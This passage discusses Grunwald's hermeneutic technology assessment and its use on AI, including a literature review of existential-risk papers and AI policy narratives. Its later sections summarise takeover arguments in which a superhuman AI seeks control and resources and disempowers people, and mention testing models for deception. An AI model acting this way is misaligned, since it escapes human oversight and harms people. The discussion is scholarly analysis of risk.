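Grunwald told Frigo that RRI can be seen as "a daughter of constructive TA", one of the design-oriented methods, with explicit ethical reflection added. The word "responsibility" seldom appeared in debates about TA, but he thinks the concern was there from the start. He considers TA much broader than RRI because it also advises political institutions. He hypothesizes that RRI fills a gap left by the market-oriented policies of the 1980s and 1990s, which weakened democratic institutions as the place where societies define the common good. He finds this role deeply ambivalent because scattered reflection on values can complement democratic decisions but cannot replace them.

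### The dispute over which corrects the other

Not everyone accepts this account of how TA and RRI are related. In *Exploring synergies*, Yaghmaei, Kwee and colleagues describe attempts to compare the two as controversial and unresolved. Harro van Lente, Tsjalling Swierstra and Pierre-Benoît Joly suggested in 2017, as a thought experiment, that RRI is a critique of TA. They argued that assessors had attended almost exclusively to "hard" impacts, which people can measure, agree are harmful and trace to a cause. They thought assessors had neglected "soft" impacts, such as effects on friendship or on people's sense of who they are, where people are often unsure which values apply. They also argued that assessors had said too little about the direction innovation should take, and that their work with stakeholders was limited in scale and paid too little attention to power.

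Michael Nentwich, who directed the TA institute in Vienna, thought most practitioners would see this as a caricature. He replied that studies of genetically modified crops had soon moved from health risks to patents on living matter and farmers' dependence on biotechnology firms. But he admitted that he had never seen a TA report mention true friendship. In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Institute had made ethics part of its assessments in the mid-1990s.

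Grunwald's work supports both sides. An assessor who asks how people came to see something as a benefit or a risk deals with the uncertainty about values that the critics had in mind. But Grunwald had to add this question to a method that lacked it, so the criticism does apply to consequentialist TA.

Delvenne agrees that assessors rarely examine their own values, but he sees RRI as a threat to TA. In his view, RRI treats innovation as good in itself and public resistance as bad, and it calls for everyone to join the debate, including people who lack the means to do so. He fears that assessors who follow the funding will only supply impact assessments for innovations that others have already planned.

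Delvenne's criticism shows that Grunwald's four steps also apply to RRI. Calling innovation "responsible" gives it a meaning. René von Schomberg at the European Commission was among those who created the label, which came to shape European research funding. He wanted innovation to achieve the "right impacts", and Delvenne asks whose impacts these are and whose interests they serve.

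## Applying the approach to artificial intelligence and its governance

Grunwald wrote about intelligent machines well before chatbots became popular. The chapter *Robots* in his 2016 book, *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation*, concerns a field with a long history and clear uses, from assembly lines to space flight, so assessors had more to go on than in the early years of nanotechnology. He was more interested in how people talk about robots, such as when they say that robots plan and decide. He argues that progress in robotics forces people to understand themselves better, so he asks whether robots can act at all, what they do when they "plan", and how this differs from human planning.

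In *Soziale Roboter*, a German essay on social robots, Grunwald holds that robots neither think nor decide. They collect data and process it with algorithms that people gave them. But people describe this in words normally used for humans, so robots seem like persons, and it sounds natural to ask about their freedom, responsibility or rights.

In the essay, Grunwald also treats such language as evidence about the present. Advertisements for Pepper, a humanoid robot, describe it as a friendly companion that makes everyone smile. He interprets this as a complaint that human companions visit too rarely or lose patience. He also cites the US soldiers in Iraq who gave a destroyed bomb-disposal robot an improvised military funeral and two medals. The soldiers treated the robot as a colleague, although it was legally a thing. He warns that if everyone came to believe that robots deserved rights,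 states might grant them, even though the robots only simulated human behaviour.

People also borrow technical terms to describe themselves, calling their senses "sensors" and their memory a "hard disk". Grunwald accepts such models as useful in medicine and objects only when people mistake the model for the human being. He argues that even asking whether a person or an algorithm drives better presupposes describing the human being as a machine with measurable outputs.

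In the 2026 interview, Frigo asks what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI". Much of Grunwald's answer disputes that phrase. He says AI calculates and has neither a will nor intentions, so it cannot dominate anything by itself. People assign dominance to it when they stop thinking for themselves and trust its results. He adds that talk of AI's dominance hides the companies that steer its development for their own business purposes, and lets them forget their responsibility.

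The point about companies holds regardless of what AI can do, because somebody chose to build and sell each system. The point about the will is weaker, because a chess program has no intentions in Grunwald's sense and still beats opponents who want to win. People could lose control by handing over their decisions, as he fears, but they could also lose it because a system carries out a long task in a way that nobody wanted or noticed. That could happen whatever people believed about the system.

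### Whether AI could assess technology

Frigo also asked whether AI could do technology assessment itself. Grunwald replied that AI can simulate TA but not do it, and assessed AI against his three dimensions of TA. On anticipation, he said that AI can only extend patterns in old data, while humans can think about the future without such data or even against it. On inclusion, he said that a chatbot does not involve anyone and can only make up what citizens or stakeholders might have said. On complexity management, he argued that AI determines relevance by statistical frequency, whereas assessors who scan for early signs of change look for weak and rare signals. He added that AI systems are black boxes, so nobody can trace how they reached a result.

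The claim about old data looks weaker now. In autumn 2026 AI systems settled long-open mathematical problems, in some cases with constructions that no mathematician had found, and these results are hard to describe as the extension of a trend.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a proof checker can establish whether a new construction works, while nobody can check a story about society in 2050 this way. But human assessors have no data from the future either, so Grunwald's argument about anticipation no longer distinguishes AI from people.

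His argument about inclusion is stronger. A text that imitates what nurses think of care robots cannot replace asking nurses, who may raise something nobody expected. However, an AI system could conduct real interviews, and Grunwald had in mind only a chatbot that answers questions. The argument about transparency is only partly convincing. By his own standard, a TA result is a chain of if-then statements that readers can check, whoever wrote it. But readers would find it harder to discover what an AI system had left out and why. Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool for assessors, for instance to analyse data or simulate possible futures.

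### A review of papers on existential risk

The main application of the hermeneutic approach to AI is a literature review, *AI going rogue?*, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil work at Grunwald's institute, and Jascha Bareis is affiliated with it. The review covers existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Following Grunwald, they hold that nobody can narrow these futures to a manageable number, so neither forecasts nor scenarios will help. They look instead for the background assumptions that make such a future seem plausible, and for what descriptions of it leave out.

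On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, 45 of them duplicates. They used the abstracts of the other 188 to choose 110 papers for closer study, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81. They examined how the papers defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how they treated time, probability and plausibility, and which material, economic and social conditions they discussed.

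Many authors defined AI by comparing it with humans and measured its progress by wins in games or scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Bareis and colleagues object that success on a test does not establish general ability. They also note the dramatic name of one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which was earlier called Humanity's Last Stand.

Many of the papers tied the loss of control to consciousness or sentience. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers found that such authors usually assumed machine consciousness without arguing for it. They also shifted from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses humans in all areas, without defining it well. A few authors avoided the problem by starting from what needs protection, such as the right to life,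 regardless of how intelligent the system threatening it is.

Numerical estimates were very common. Several papers cited a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Leonard Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look precise and its authors look like experts. A claim that some measure would cut the risk by a given percentage also pressures readers to adopt that measure. Other authors expected a sudden leap to superintelligence, which suggests little time remains to act.

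Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. David Thorstad's was one exception. He argued that growth in AI's abilities would run into physical limits, such as how small transistors can be made. Leggett argued that corporations already form a machine that manipulates people in pursuit of returns on capital. This argument resembles Grunwald's point about who is behind AI.

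The reviewers turned these findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. In shortened form, it covers the following questions:

| What to examine | Questions about the authors of an AI future |
|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do they rely on games and benchmarks? Do they equate human and machine abilities? Which metaphors do they use? |
| Loss of control | Do they bring in criteria such as consciousness? Do they switch from AI to AGI, and what would prove that AGI had arrived? |
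| Development over time | Do they expect linear, exponential or contingent growth? Do they treat the risk as calculable? How confident is their tone? |
| Social and material conditions | Do they discuss economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation? |
| Interests | Do they or their organisations gain from drawing attention to AI? |

### From a warning to a bill

Bareis and colleagues begin with examples of how such futures reach politics, and Grunwald's hermeneutic circle helps order them. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public topic, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) followed with a statement, signed by AI experts and public figures, that gave the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

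Elon Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, so this was not the first stimulus. The statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war mattered more than its warning, because governments are responsible for dealing with those risks and the comparison made AI their responsibility too. The statement was a single sentence that did not explain how extinction would happen, and people with quite different reasons for concern could sign it.

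In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated and backed the warning from scientists and company heads.

The debate led to a bill in California, SB 1047, which CAIS helped to draft. It would have created an oversight board, required safety tests for AI models and made large technology companies legally liable. Critics disputed the meaning behind the bill and argued that such proposals drew attention to speculative threats and away from harm that AI already causes. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Bareis and colleagues incorrectly date the veto to August.

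A regulator can learn from this history to separate a proposal from the story that came with it. The reviewers quote a description of the bill as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Judging the bill by that phrase means accepting or rejecting a forecast. A regulator can also ask what a safety test would cost, what it would detect and who would pay after an accident. Much of this matters even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely.

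How much the statement achieved is unknown. Von der Leyen quoted it, but Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe the EU's AI Act as focused on present harms. CAIS helped draft SB 1047, which is stronger evidence of influence, although legislators might have backed similar rules for other reasons. Regulators also can't use this history to judge how likely extinction is.

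### Stories of progress

Governments have also told hopeful stories about AI. Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of the study, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that the state had to lead. Their visions differed culturally, politically and economically. Each vision also constrained the government that issued it, because investments have to bring returns and voters expect politicians to keep promises. In Grunwald's circle, this is the stage at which a story has practical effects.

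The study is part of Bareis's (2025) dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, which calls policymakers "epic storytellers" as well as regulators. The dissertation also covers military AI, where definitions matter as much as stories. In 2018 Germany told a United Nations forum that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. This definition excludes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without being self-aware. States at the forum could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed.

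Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one hopeful text about AI with two critical ones. The hopeful text is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up AI. The critical texts are by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present injustice. They examine how each text describes the future, social order, the role of science and people's power to change course. Andreessen foresees abundance through growth, and presents entrepreneurs as heroes and regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and treats refusing a harmful system as a legitimate choice.

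Andreessen's manifesto would do badly on the reviewers' checklist, because he invests in technology companies and his claim that more technology can solve any material problem is at least as bold as a forecast of extinction. Yet Bareis and colleagues name him among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading suggests the opposite, since Andreessen dismisses cautionary views of technology as irrational.

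They conclude that each of the three perspectives presents AI's course as predetermined and so narrows the choices that politicians consider. This conclusion fits Andreessen better than MIRI, which calls for an international halt or strict regulation, or DAIR, which thinks people can reject AI altogether. They also use only one text per group, which is little evidence for describing a whole movement. Bakiner, by comparison, studied 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different stakeholder groups framed their concerns about AI in conflicting ways.

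### Whether the risk is implausible

Bareis and colleagues conclude that futures of existential risk from AI are "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They deny that these futures are plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize.

Their selection of papers is too narrow to support so broad a verdict. They left out blogs, books and other work without peer review because they expected indexed journals to contain the most carefully argued papers, although earlier reviewers had found that work without peer review dominates the debate. Much technical research on AI safety appears first in preprints and laboratory reports. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users also has no need to mention extinction, and the search would have missed a paper that didn't. The search ended 16 months before the review came out. The reviewers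 concede that the databases do not cover every scientific view, and remark that critics of the risk seem to publish elsewhere, but so do many people who study the risk.

Interpreting a larger collection of papers would still not have been enough to support the verdict, because a dramatic story can be true and someone with a financial interest can be right. An argument that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete, but the outcome is implausible only if a shortage of chips would prevent it. Thorstad's argument about physical limits is the right kind to support the verdict, but engineers and economists would have to test it, and companies can add computing power by buying more chips even if transistors stop shrinking.

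The case for taking the risk seriously also rests on fewer assumptions than the reviewers suggest. Oldenburg and Papyshev report MIRI's argument that an AI more intelligent than humans would pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, seek control and resources to achieve them, and disempower or kill people, either directly or as a side effect. This argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious. Neither does Dung's account, which Bareis and colleagues quote. It requires only that AI surpass humans in strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and have some competence in many others.

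Critics of this case can ask, for example, why training would produce goals that nobody intended, or why developers would fail to notice in time. An interpreter can identify these premises, but testing them requires experiments on AI systems and observation of how they behave in use. Incidents such as the one that METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated in August 2026 provide such evidence. Under Grunwald's own rule that the method should fit the available knowledge, assessors should therefore now use other methods alongside the hermeneutic one.
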